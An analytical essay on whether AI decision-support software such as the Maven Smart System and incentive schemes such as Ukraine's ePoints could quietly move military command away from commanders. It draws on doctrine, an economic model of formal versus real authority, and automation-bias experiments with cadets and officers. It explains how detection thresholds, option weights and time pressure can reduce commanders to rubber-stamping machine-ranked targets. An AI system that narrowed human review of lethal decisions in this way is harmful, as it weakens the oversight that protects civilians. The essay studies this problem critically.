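# Could AI and civilian management methods lead military commanders to give up command to automated incentives?

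## What command is, and what giving it up would mean

Military command is the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct other people by orders, together with responsibility for the results. The law backs this authority, and a soldier who refuses a lawful order can face a court. Companies also get people to act through bonuses, published rankings and, in ride-hailing and delivery work, software that assigns and rates workers with little human supervision. Some armed forces have started to borrow such methods, while software takes over more of the thinking that comes before a military decision. These two trends raise the question of whether commanders might hand their authority to systems that steer people by points, prices or rankings, either deliberately or without quite noticing. Research on command, incentives and automation has mostly been done separately, so an answer has to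 combine findings from all three and rely partly on inference.

Suppose a defence ministry wants its drone units to destroy more enemy radars. It can send an order down the chain of command for a particular brigade to hunt radars in a particular sector, starting Monday. Or it can raise the reward, so that a confirmed radar kill earns a unit three times as many points as last month, which the unit can spend on new drones. (Ukraine runs a scheme of roughly this kind, called ePoints.) Both methods might well destroy more radars. But when the ministry gives an order, a named officer has chosen the unit, has accepted that it will do less of something else, and will answer for it if the hunt goes badly. When the ministry raises the reward instead, each unit decides for itself whether hunting radars is worth the effort. Someone in the ministry still set the reward, but it is harder to say whether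 that person is commanding anyone.

### Command, control, management and leadership

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the lawful authority that rank or assignment gives a commander over subordinates. It lists four elements: authority, responsibility, decision making and leadership. It also states that a person commands, "not an organization or a headquarters". The British Army's definition is also based on one person's authority to direct, coordinate and control forces. A British staff-course essay, *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, quotes that definition and criticises it as too thin. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues report it in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), adds accountability to the authority and responsibility a commander has, and describes what a commander does as deciding and leading.

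NATO's centre of expertise on command and control surveyed the field for *Mapping of C2* (NATO C2COE, 2020) and found only one commonly agreed definition. It covers command and control together and appears in a glossary for communications staff rather than in doctrine.

Control means monitoring how people carry out orders and making corrections. The U.S. Army calls it more science than art because it deals with things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons. It overlaps heavily with management, the work of arranging people, money and material to meet set goals efficiently. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) reproduces the American joint definition, which explains control as managing and directing forces within the commander's authority. In the Army manual, commanders differ from managers in having the legal power to enforce orders.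 If business methods and software enter a headquarters, they will therefore most likely start with the work a staff can measure.

The leadership scholar Keith Grint matches three kinds of authority to three kinds of problem, and *Commandership* (Gentzler and Turner, 2020) adapts his scheme for officers. Command means giving answers in a crisis, when there is little doubt about what to do and no time to discuss it. Management means applying a known process to a problem that people have solved before. Leadership means asking questions, and suits tangled problems where nobody can trace cause and effect. Gentzler and Turner find this definition of command too narrow because it reduces the commander to someone barking instructions, and they argue that a good commander moves between all three. Their objection has merit, since American doctrine treats war as chaotic and uncertain throughout, and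 a kind of command that worked only where there was little doubt would be of small use.

The Army defines leadership as influencing people by giving them purpose, direction and motivation. Scholars disagree about whether leadership is part of command. British doctrine makes it one of three functions of command, along with control and decision-making. The historian Gary Sheffield limits leadership to inspiring and motivating, and treats command as a separate, managerial function. The staff-course essay's argument for the British view is that fear and exhaustion can wreck any plan, so a leader who dispels them is doing part of the work of command.

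This disagreement matters here because a ministry that handed motivation over to a bonus scheme would be giving up part of command if doctrine is right, but not if Sheffield is right.

There is also disagreement over whether command can belong to more than one person. The sociologist King (2019), in *Command in the Twenty-First Century*, studied how major-generals run divisions, formations of about 20,000 troops, in the American, British, French and German armies. He argues that operations have become too complex for one person, so "collective command" has replaced the lone general, and commanders, deputies, subordinates and staff now decide as a close professional team. When King interviewed the American generals James Mattis and David Petraeus, both rejected the idea. Petraeus said that there is one commander and everybody else supports that commander. Rupert Smith, who commanded a British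 division in the 1991 Gulf War, accepted that the change might be happening but thought it shouldn't be. King grants that generals remain the primary decision-makers. Generals can therefore share much of the decision-making without anyone concluding that they have given up command.

### What a command system does

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld treated command as a function that an army must perform more or less continuously to exist at all. The staff-course essay condenses his account into a sequence: gathering information, processing it to understand the situation, selecting objectives, designing courses of action (candidate plans for the commander to choose from), sending out orders, and coordinating and supervising their execution.

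The radar bonus covers only part of this list. The ministry gathers information, since it has to confirm each hit. It selects an objective by setting the price, and it supervises to a limited extent by counting hits. But it doesn't design courses of action or send orders to attack, so the crews do this among themselves or it doesn't get done. Decision-support software filters data and proposes or ranks options for a person who formally decides, so it covers processing the information and drafting the courses of action. Neither tool alone does everything on van Creveld's list, but a system that combined them would come much closer.

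An army needs all this because war is uncertain. The enemy thinks and adapts, soldiers tire, equipment fails, and luck plays its part. Van Creveld held that an organisation short of information has only two options, to process more of it or to arrange itself and its task so as to need less. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of American military doctrine, uses this passage as its epigraph. Bigger staffs and better software help an army process more information, while delegation reduces how much it needs. A reward arguably does the same as delegation, because a ministry that pays crews for destroying radars need not know which crew is closest to one.

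### Mission command

Most Western armies officially command by delegation. Under this approach, called mission command, the superior states the purpose and the subordinate chooses how to achieve it. The U.S. Army traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena, when Prussian officers came to accept that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. German regulations codified it in 1888.

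Under mission command, the commander issues an intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end. Orders then assign tasks and resources but leave out the method. Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within the intent, including when the original order has stopped making sense. During the Falklands War of 1982, the commander of 3 Commando Brigade could not trust his radios, so he gave his orders face to face before battle and told his battalion commanders what he wanted but not how to do it. Otherwise, as the staff-course essay points out, they would have had to wait for another meeting or risk an insecure radio call in the middle of a fight.

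Commanders still have to judge how much to delegate. A river crossing under fire needs tight coordination, while a pursuit goes better when subordinates act on their own. Commanders are also not allowed to delegate certain decisions. Practice varies more than doctrine. Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences among the Western militaries that claim to follow the approach.

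A reward scheme can look like mission command taken one step further, with even less instruction from above. The resemblance is real but it breaks down quickly. Under mission command the subordinate is free to choose the method; under the radar bonus the unit is free to ignore radars altogether. An intent also covers cases nobody listed. If enemy infantry breaks through while a crew is stalking a radar, a crew that knows its commander's intent knows to drop the radar. A table of points has no line for that unless someone adds one in time. Supplies differ too. The Army manual has commanders allocate resources according to the task ahead, whereas a bonus hands them out for results already achieved, so a unit with a hard task and a poor recent score would go short. (The comparison is an inference. The manual's writers were not thinking about points.)

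### Four ways to get a radar hit

Besides giving an order or offering a bonus, the ministry could try to persuade the crews by sending an officer round the units to explain that these radars guide the missiles that keep shooting down their own side's aircraft. It could also rearrange the crews' choices, for instance by having the targeting software put radars at the top of the screen. The ministry therefore has four means of inducing action: orders, incentives, persuasion and the arrangement of choices.

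Amitai Etzioni, in *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), distinguished three kinds of compliance among people at the bottom of an organisation. Coercive compliance rests on force or the threat of it, utilitarian compliance on pay, and normative compliance on shared belief and esteem. Charles Lindblom, in *Politics and Markets* (1977), divided social control into authority, exchange and persuasion. Etzioni's utilitarian compliance is nearly the same as Lindblom's exchange, and normative compliance is close to persuasion.

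The two lists treat orders differently. Etzioni's coercion works through fear of punishment, while Lindblom's authority works because people have accepted a standing rule that they will obey, so the person in charge need not threaten or bargain each time. A military order relies on both, but usually mainly on the standing rule. Neither list has an obvious place for the arrangement of choices, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised as "choice architecture" in *Nudge* (2008). It belongs here because decision-support software mostly arranges choices by ranking and filtering them.

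Armies have always mixed the four. The U.S. Army tells its commanders to lead by personal example, persuasion and compulsion. That list omits reward, but every army hands out pay, promotion, medals and leave, and navies once paid crews a share of the ships they captured. In Vietnam, according to the staff-course essay, Australian and New Zealand commanders kept up morale with leave centres and amenities in base camps. American commanders did worse at maintaining morale there, but by the 1991 Gulf War they had learned to give their troops a clear political purpose. Etzioni classed combat units as part normative and part coercive.

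A bonus in an army therefore doesn't by itself show that commanders have given up command. Soldiers who get a medal for destroying a radar were usually already under orders to attack it. It would be new for a bonus to replace the order, so that the bonus determined what each unit went after and what it left undone.

### Where the thinking happens

Command-and-control theorists use four domains to describe where decisions arise. David Alberts and colleagues distinguished the physical, information and cognitive domains in *Understanding Information Age Warfare* (2001), written for the U.S. Department of Defense, and theorists soon added a social domain. The radar and the drone are in the physical domain. The video feed, the coordinates and the tally of points are in the information domain. The cognitive domain is in people's heads, where they perceive the situation, make sense of it and decide.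 The social domain includes the trust, rank, rivalry and talk between people.

In this framework, decision-support software operates in the information domain but does work that used to happen in the cognitive domain. An incentive changes what the crew thinks about, though the crew still does the thinking. A public ranking of units also affects the social domain.

Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999) argued in *Command Concepts*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the essence of command is the "command concept", the commander's vision of the coming operation, which shapes the decisions made during it. They tested the idea against six modern battles, including Midway, Inchon and Operation Market Garden, the failed Allied airborne attack at Arnhem. The battles illustrate the theory more than they prove it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it and sometimes had to infer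 what the ideal concept would have been.

In the extreme case that Builder and colleagues describe, the commander's concept is so sound, and subordinates understand it so well, that the commander could leave the field before the fighting began. A published reward rule seems to offer the same convenience, since the commander could set the rewards and leave. But Builder and colleagues also required a good concept to include the signs that it is failing and a plan for when it does. A reward rule contains no such signs, so someone with an idea of what the radars were for has to keep watching.

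"Cognitive domain" has a second military meaning, unrelated to a commander's own thinking. Writers on cognitive warfare, which targets the minds of an enemy's soldiers and public, want to recognise the mind as an arena of operations alongside land or sea. Spain and Poland have done so, according to *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, while NATO keeps to five domains: maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. The paper argues against adding a sixth because cognitive effects are too entangled with action in the existing domains to plan for separately. This dispute does not affect whether a points table can replace an order.

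### Three questions about who is in command

Definitions alone will not show whether command has moved, because a legal definition can stay fixed while the work changes underneath it. Three practical questions do better:

- Who sets the aims and priorities?
- Who can refuse or override in time?
- Who answers for the result?

Whether the radar bonus amounts to giving up command depends on how the ministry runs it. If an officer reviews the prices each week and raises the one for radars because an air operation is coming, a person is still setting priorities, though by an unusual method. If software automatically reprices targets from last week's losses, the only person who has set priorities is whoever wrote the formula.

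Commanders must be able to override the incentives in time to stop an attack. Brigade commanders still have command, in the sense that matters, if they can pull a crew off a radar and the crew will obey even though it loses points, but not if they learn about the attack from the next morning's scoreboard. Crews also need the power to refuse, since they may be the first to notice that the "radar" is an ambulance.

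Responsibility is the hardest to shift. The day before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower drafted a note in case they failed, which Gentzler and Turner quote: "If any blame or fault attaches to the attempt it is mine alone." Under American doctrine, too, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. The answer to the third question will therefore nearly always be a named person. But that person may be someone to blame without being a commander, because command also requires a say over the aims and a real chance to intervene.

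Command could pass to a system openly. A government might rewrite its regulations so that scores determine targets and supplies, and officers lose the power to redirect them. Someone would have to propose, sign and defend this change, and the legal definitions would be an obstacle. Gentzler and Turner state flatly that no machine can exercise command. They are right under the doctrinal definitions, which give the authority to a person. However, their statement does not address the possibility that an officer keeps this authority formally but no longer controls the decisions in practice.

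That can happen without any machine. When Stanley McChrystal commanded American special operations forces in Iraq from 2003 to 2008, his staff used to wake him to approve life-or-death decisions. In a passage that King quotes, McChrystal wrote that he enjoyed feeling needed until he saw that he usually knew only what the officer in front of him had just said. His approval was a "rubber stamp" that slowed things down and sometimes let the target get away. Economists would say that he held formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but that whoever had the information held real authority, the actual influence over the decision. To fix this, McChrystal delegated the decisions to officers who knew more, and they were people he could question, overrule or dismiss.

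McGiffin expects machines to "gradually take a greater share of the decision loop" as they get better at deciding in line with what a commander wants. No one would formally hand over command, so on the day the system arrives, the answer to all three questions would still be the commander. To detect any later shift, someone would have to ask the questions again a year later about an ordinary night's work.

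## How decision-support software can move a decision away from the commander

Decision-support software leaves the final approval with the commander, but how much the commander decides depends on what the software and the people who set it up have already determined.

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, describes Maven as a command-and-control platform that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and automatically identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy head of the Pentagon, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by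 the end of September, which brings stable, long-term funding. He wrote that he wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone of our strategy".

Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that, according to a senior official, Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the American campaign against Iran began. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. His figure doesn't show how long an officer spent on each approval, because many commanders shared the work and he did not say how many of the targets the software had found. Stanley was also promoting the system, which Feinberg had placed under his office.

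### From sensor to approval

Suppose a brigade uses such a system to hunt the enemy radar from the earlier example. The case is hypothetical, but decision-support systems generally go through stages like these.

Data come in from drones, satellites, ground sensors and written reports, but someone has already chosen where the sensors look and which agencies share what they collect. If no drone flew over a valley, a radar hidden there will not appear on anyone's screen. The commander makes some of these choices, because American targeting follows a cycle of decide, detect, deliver and assess, which sets priorities before the search begins. Others are made far from the commander. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes a layer of "foundational data" beneath the daily feeds: national maps, strategic intelligence, supply networks and policy documents.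 These change slowly, and everyone who relies on them takes them as given.

The system then shows the commander only a small part of what it has received. A detection program typically scores each object in an image by how closely it resembles a radar, and displays only the objects above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the program does not display a radar under camouflage netting that scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 would reveal the radar, but perhaps also two hundred lorries as false alarms. Whoever set the threshold has made a military judgement about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one radar. The commander can inspect and dismiss a false alarm, but an omission is much harder to overrule because nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

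The objects that remain go into a common picture. Pfaff explains that the software relies on an ontology, a set of categories and the relations between them, and gathers everything known about one person, place or thing into a single "bucket". By this stage, it has matched last night's radio emission with this morning's photograph and classified both as "radar" rather than "decoy". The categories rely on assumptions. In one of Pfaff's examples, only supply trucks have three axles and travel in convoys, so a three-axle truck in a convoy must be a supply truck. If refugees start travelling in convoys of three-axle trucks, that rule is no longer true, but the map will still show their trucks with the supply-truck icon.

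A battlefield picture built by software can also show a commander things a busy staff would miss. Pfaff describes armoured vehicles in a valley, spaced too widely for defence and too irregularly for an attack. People might have dismissed the pattern as noise, but the software flags it, and the soldiers start asking whether the vehicles are a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defence.

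The system next generates and ranks courses of action. Suppose it offers two ways to destroy the radar. An immediate missile strike scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for the safety of civilians, while a drone strike at dawn scores 5 for speed and 9 for safety. If speed counts for 70 per cent of the total, the missile wins by 7.5 to 6.2. If speed counts for 40 per cent, the drone wins by 7.4 to 6.0. The ranking changes even though the radar and the village beside it are the same in both cases. The weights serve the function of the commander's intent, yet someone may have chosen them months ago for a different operation. The list may also omit a sensible option, such as leaving the radar running because signals analysts are learning from it.

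Some of the figures attached to an option may not be calculated. Pfaff says that Scale Donovan, an AI planning platform, is like most such systems in lacking the means to compute terrain and movement. If a planner asks it how fast a column can move, its answer will be a guess.

Finally, a person approves. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, and the stages above are consistent with that. But picking from a ranked list is much narrower than selecting a target from everything on the battlefield. The commander can accept an option, refuse them all or take the time to ask for something else.

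### A model of the rubber stamp

McChrystal called his own approvals a rubber stamp. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic model of why a sensible superior might end up rubber-stamping an adviser's choices. The paper was written with company boards and managers in mind, but the set-up is general. A superior has the right to decide between several options, and an adviser investigates them for her. At the start neither knows which options are good, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

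The superior studies the options and learns the best one with probability E. If she succeeds, she picks it, whatever the adviser thinks. The adviser learns about the options with probability e. If he knows and she doesn't, he recommends the option he likes best, and she accepts it because her alternatives are to do nothing or to guess. His favourite suits her with probability a. If neither of them knows, nothing happens.

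If the best option is worth B to her, her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

B[E + (1 − E)ea]

The E inside the brackets covers the cases she settles herself. The rest covers the cases where she doesn't know the answer but the adviser does, and his choice happens to suit her. As an example, suppose B = 1, e = 0.9 and a = 0.8, and time pressure cuts her chance of finding the answer herself from 0.6 to 0.1.

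| | With time to study (E = 0.6) | Under time pressure (E = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior settles the case herself | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Adviser settles it | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Superior's expected benefit | 0.888 | 0.748 |

The adviser's share of the decisions more than doubles, though the superior's formal authority does not change. Her benefit falls by only about a sixth. An organisation that judged itself by results could easily miss the shift, because it would see slightly worse results and no change in who signs. The superior in this model isn't lazy or gullible, so officers who also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, will hand over more than she does.

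An inspector cannot detect the shift just by counting how often the superior overrules the adviser, because the rate can fall either when she checks his advice less or when the advice improves. In a simple version of the model, she overrules him when both know the options and prefer different ones, which has probability E × e × (1 − a). This rate falls from 10.8 per cent to 1.8 per cent as time runs short. It would also fall to 1.8 per cent if she kept studying as carefully as before and his recommendations improved until they suited her about 97 per cent of the time. Aghion and Tirole point out that the count also misses proposals that advisers withhold because they expect a refusal.

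They also work out how long a superior should spend checking a proposal when delay is costly. Each minute of delay loses some benefit, as when a radar goes on threatening aircraft until someone destroys it. Leaving out their discounting of future gains, she should accept at once, without checking anything, if

a/(1 − a) ≥ hT

Here T is the number of minutes until the opportunity closes, and h is the chance per minute, when she starts checking, that she will find the best option. With a = 0.8, the left-hand side is 4, so if h is 0.1, she should approve without checking whenever the opportunity closes in 40 minutes or less. With a = 0.95, the limit rises to 190 minutes. Better advice therefore makes it reasonable to skip the check even when she has hours to spare.

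In the model, bonuses also increase the adviser's real authority. If he earns a reward when the superior does well, he searches harder for good options, and she has less reason to check. Aghion and Tirole connect this to General Electric in the 1980s. Its head office ran the long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses, with little planning or attention, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good incentives were harder to design. If armed forces behave the same way, commanders will stop supervising first where results are easiest to count. This is an extrapolation from companies, but it is one way software and incentives could reinforce each other.

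### When the adviser is software

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, so applying their model to software is an inference, and the fit is imperfect in several places. A human adviser might recommend a project because it would help his career, and *a* measures how often such a project is also what his superior wants. Software has no interests of its own, so *a* has to stand for how well the training data, thresholds and weights chosen by designers and administrators match what this commander wants on this night. An enemy who changes his camouflage lowers *a* without anyone in the headquarters touching a setting, and the commander may go on trusting the old value.

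Software also doesn't try harder when nobody is watching. In the model, a superior who interferes less gets a more energetic adviser, since his work is more likely to count. The effect is strong enough that Aghion and Tirole find it best for firms to keep their managers somewhat overloaded. In the example above, a human adviser might respond to the time pressure by raising e from 0.9 to 1, which would bring the superior's benefit back up to 0.82. A program gives no such compensation, so the commander bears the loss of control in full. (The company that makes the program might put in more work, but it is unlikely to do so during the battle.)

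The basic model also understates the harm a bad decision can do in war. In its example, a superior whose adviser makes an unsuitable choice at worst gains nothing, whereas a strike on the wrong building kills people. If a bad recommendation does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the expected benefit falls from 0.672 to 0.262 as time runs short, a loss of about 60 per cent, compared with a sixth in the basic model. Accepting the advice is still slightly better than doing nothing, but if a mistake does more than four times as much harm as a success does good, an uninformed commander should refuse every recommendation.

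In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole suggest a better response than refusing everything. If some options are harmful, the superior can withhold approval until the adviser shows her that the proposal isn't one of them. A commander could likewise insist on recent imagery of the building before approving any strike, however urgent. This only works with hard information, which the superior can verify for herself, and not with soft information, which is only a suggestion.

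Pfaff makes a similar distinction between kinds of machine output. A person can check the sensor data when software labels an object as a tank, but has nothing to check yet when it proposes a plan or estimates what the enemy intends. Even afterwards, the outcome proves little, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff's historical example is Vicksburg in 1863, where General Grant left his supply lines behind and marched between two enemy forces. His subordinate Sherman did not see what Grant saw, and neither man had an independent way to judge the plan's chances. Commanders who receive unexpected advice from software may be in Sherman's position, and more time would not necessarily help them.

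The most serious difficulty with E is that the model assumes the superior learns about the options separately from the adviser, whereas a commander who doubts a recommendation will often check it on the same screen, against the same filtered data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. Having fewer systems reduces copying and contradictions between them, but probably also leaves fewer places to get a second opinion. A commander could therefore spend an hour on a decision and still have a low E.

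Pfaff would object to dividing the work between a superior and an adviser. He argues that AI speeds up military decisions but also redistributes the thinking across people, data, models and institutions, so that knowledge comes from their interaction rather than from any one person. He compares this to a pilot with a checklist, who knows how to fly but relies on the card for part of the necessary knowledge. On this view, one should ask whether the whole arrangement fits its surroundings well enough to produce useful understanding and correct itself, and it makes little sense to ask whether the commander or the software decided a case.

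This is a better description of how a headquarters works, and it allows for gains as well as lost control. Pfaff cites research on the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support element used AI to do with 20 people what had needed significantly more during the Iraq War. He expects staffs to spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. The economists' model can represent such a gain. If software raises e from 0.6 to 0.9 and the commander keeps checking as before, with E at 0.6, the expected benefit rises from 0.792 to 0.888, even though the adviser now settles 36 per cent of cases instead of 24. The commander can therefore lose some real authority and still be better off. But if the time saved goes into approving more strikes and E drops to 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 0.748, which is lower than before the software arrived.

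Pfaff's description can't establish who is in command. A network can produce knowledge, but it can't be tried by court-martial, and Pfaff leaves judgement and responsibility with people.

### Authority moves to the designers

In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves "upstream" into design, programming and authorisation. It spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to attribute a particular action to any one of them. In the second part, they set out five levels of autonomy.

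| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decide directly |
| 2. Advisory | Orders the options, predicts outcomes, shapes courses of action | Decide, with reliance on the system |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watch, and step in if necessary |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Design and authorise in advance |
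| 5. High | Directs its own actions in complex environments | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action |

Maven, as officials describe it, belongs at the first two levels. Annett and Giordano say the decision moves upstream at level four, but the radar example suggests that part of it moves much earlier. The detection threshold and the weights on speed and safety are upstream decisions, even in a system that only gives advice. Annett and Giordano's account of level two comes close to this, since they say that framing starts to shape perception there before anyone deliberates. They also say that early uses of AI in intelligence and surveillance have already shown options narrowing before human review, though they cite no study of it.

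"Designers" here includes engineers at Palantir and staff in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which Feinberg ordered to take over Maven from the agency that handles geospatial intelligence. Suppliers outside the chain of command may also have chosen some settings, such as a language model's safety guardrails. Maven has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and the March wire story noted that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a months-long dispute over the model's guardrails.

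Users also change the software and processes they are given. Stanley said that the operational community reconstructs the processes his office sends out, and in Pfaff's valley example the soldiers adjust the model's parameters themselves. Authority can therefore stay within the chain of command even when decisions are made earlier, in the choice of settings. A commander who sets the threshold before an operation, knows what it will hide and can change it the same day is still commanding, as is a ministry that reviews its radar bonus every week. The problem starts when nobody in the headquarters knows who chose the threshold.

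Even a commander who knows the settings may find it hard to stop a process that is already moving. By the time the radar strike reaches the approval screen, the system may have diverted a drone to watch the site and reserved a missile, and the next target is waiting. The commander can approve the strike with one click but would have to undo other people's work to refuse it. The term "automation momentum", from a NATO white paper of March 2026, describes this pressure well. Annett and Giordano make a similar point when they write that friction used to force people to pause, reflect and take responsibility, and that AI erodes it.

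Annett and Giordano also worry about what happens after a strike. Commanders often learn its effect through the same data systems that recommended it. If a radar stops transmitting because its crew switched it off and drove away, the software may record it as destroyed. That false success then feeds into the next recommendation, and the system looks more accurate than it is. Preventing this requires continuous checks against conditions on the ground, which take up some of the time the software saved. Annett and Giordano recognise this tension and propose compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, outputs that users can understand, and auditable decision logs.

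### Staffs filter too

Officers may reply that none of this is new. Generals have never read every report, and staffs have always decided which information and courses of action to show them. Some staffs have put the option they favoured between two bad ones so that the general would choose it. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) similarly argues that military AI in general creates no new kinds of vulnerability, though it leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

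Some writers go further and treat machine filtering as a benefit to commanders. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a Ukrainian commander, Shevchenko, who receives a single alert about an armoured column halted three kilometres to the north. The AI suggests that the site may be an artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without looking at the full feeds, while analysts at headquarters continue to study the wider battle. The essay presents this as mission command at its best, with the commander free of data overload. It is also a clear case of a low E, because Shevchenko has no separate grounds for thinking the column is artillery. The example succeeds because the AI's suggestion turns out to be useful.

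Like a human staff, software that filters information can leave a commander with formal authority but little real control over the decision. Software even has some advantages. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's withholds information, because a better-informed superior might overrule him. A program has no such motive. It can also keep a record of what it left out, which an inspector could replay, while a staff officer who discards a report usually leaves no trace.

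It holds less well when the commander wants to argue. A staff officer can say why the eastern valley isn't on the map, and the answer may be revealing even when it's bad. Pfaff warns that machine-learning systems often can't show their users how they reached a result, and that exhausted people in combat are poorly placed to test it. Older staffs also disagreed among themselves. Intelligence, signals and logistics sections each had their own data, and combining it took slow cross-talk and repeated briefings. Pfaff counts this mainly as a cost, and he admits that his picture of the old system is a deliberate straw man. But arguments between sections were also a check, since the logistics officer might know that the supposed radar site had been receiving flour. A single platform could display such disagreements, but it could just as easily hide them by merging the data into one icon.

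Software can also spread an error further than a bad intelligence officer, who misleads one headquarters while neighbouring brigades rely on their own officers. A badly chosen default in software with 100,000 users could mislead many headquarters at once and in the same way. Checking with a neighbouring brigade would then seem to confirm the mistake, because its staff would be relying on the same default.

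Finally, the staff works for the commander. A general who dislikes how the staff filters reports can tell the chief of staff to change it, and can replace a chief of staff who doesn't. A brigade commander who dislikes a default in Maven may have to persuade an office in the Pentagon, which may have to persuade a contractor, and the commander has no authority over either.

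## What trials and wartime use show about officers and machine advice

How much a commander still decides depends partly on how people respond to a machine's advice. They may rely on it too much (automation bias) or reject it despite good evidence that it beats their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Researchers have found signs of both, sometimes in the same people. However, only some of their participants were serving officers, and the longest trials described below lasted two weeks.

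### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Much of the recent work starts from an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022 they asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could change their answers. The recommendation was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, who was either extensively tested or still in testing, and the researchers randomized whether it was right. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

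In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets become officers, as second lieutenants, when they graduate. They took part for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

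| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials in which the person switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row leaves out the trials in which the AI was right and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. On either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians did.

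Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, though they accept that they can't prove it. The first row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but those scores come from only five rounds, so they are only a rough measure of skill.

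Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include people who had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues describe filtering for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals look unfiltered. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and they count 516. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would be counted as averse to algorithms.

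The most useful result for the question of command is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers labelled the adviser as extensively tested as when they labelled it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response to these labels as good calibration, which it would be if the labels were accurate, but in the experiment the labels had no connection with whether the advice was right. Cadets who trust such a label are relying on whoever wrote it, so the testing office holds some of the real authority over their decisions. Kahn and colleagues also warn that soldiers could be told under standing procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Senior officers would then be responsible for the mistake, even if the soldier using the software was careful.

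### What senior officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior serving officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the services choose their generals and admirals from this group. He asked them to consider a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The versions varied at random in nine features, such as precision, degree of autonomy, civilian deaths and who regulated the system.

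Lushenko reports the ratings on a 0-to-1 scale. Converted back to the original scale, they averaged about 3.7 for systems that shared control with a human and 3.4 for fully autonomous ones. The most precise systems scored 3.8 and the least precise 3.4. Civilian deaths mattered most, and versions with the highest number scored about 2.9. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made little difference to the officers, which counts against the expectation that fear of an arms race will overcome their doubts.

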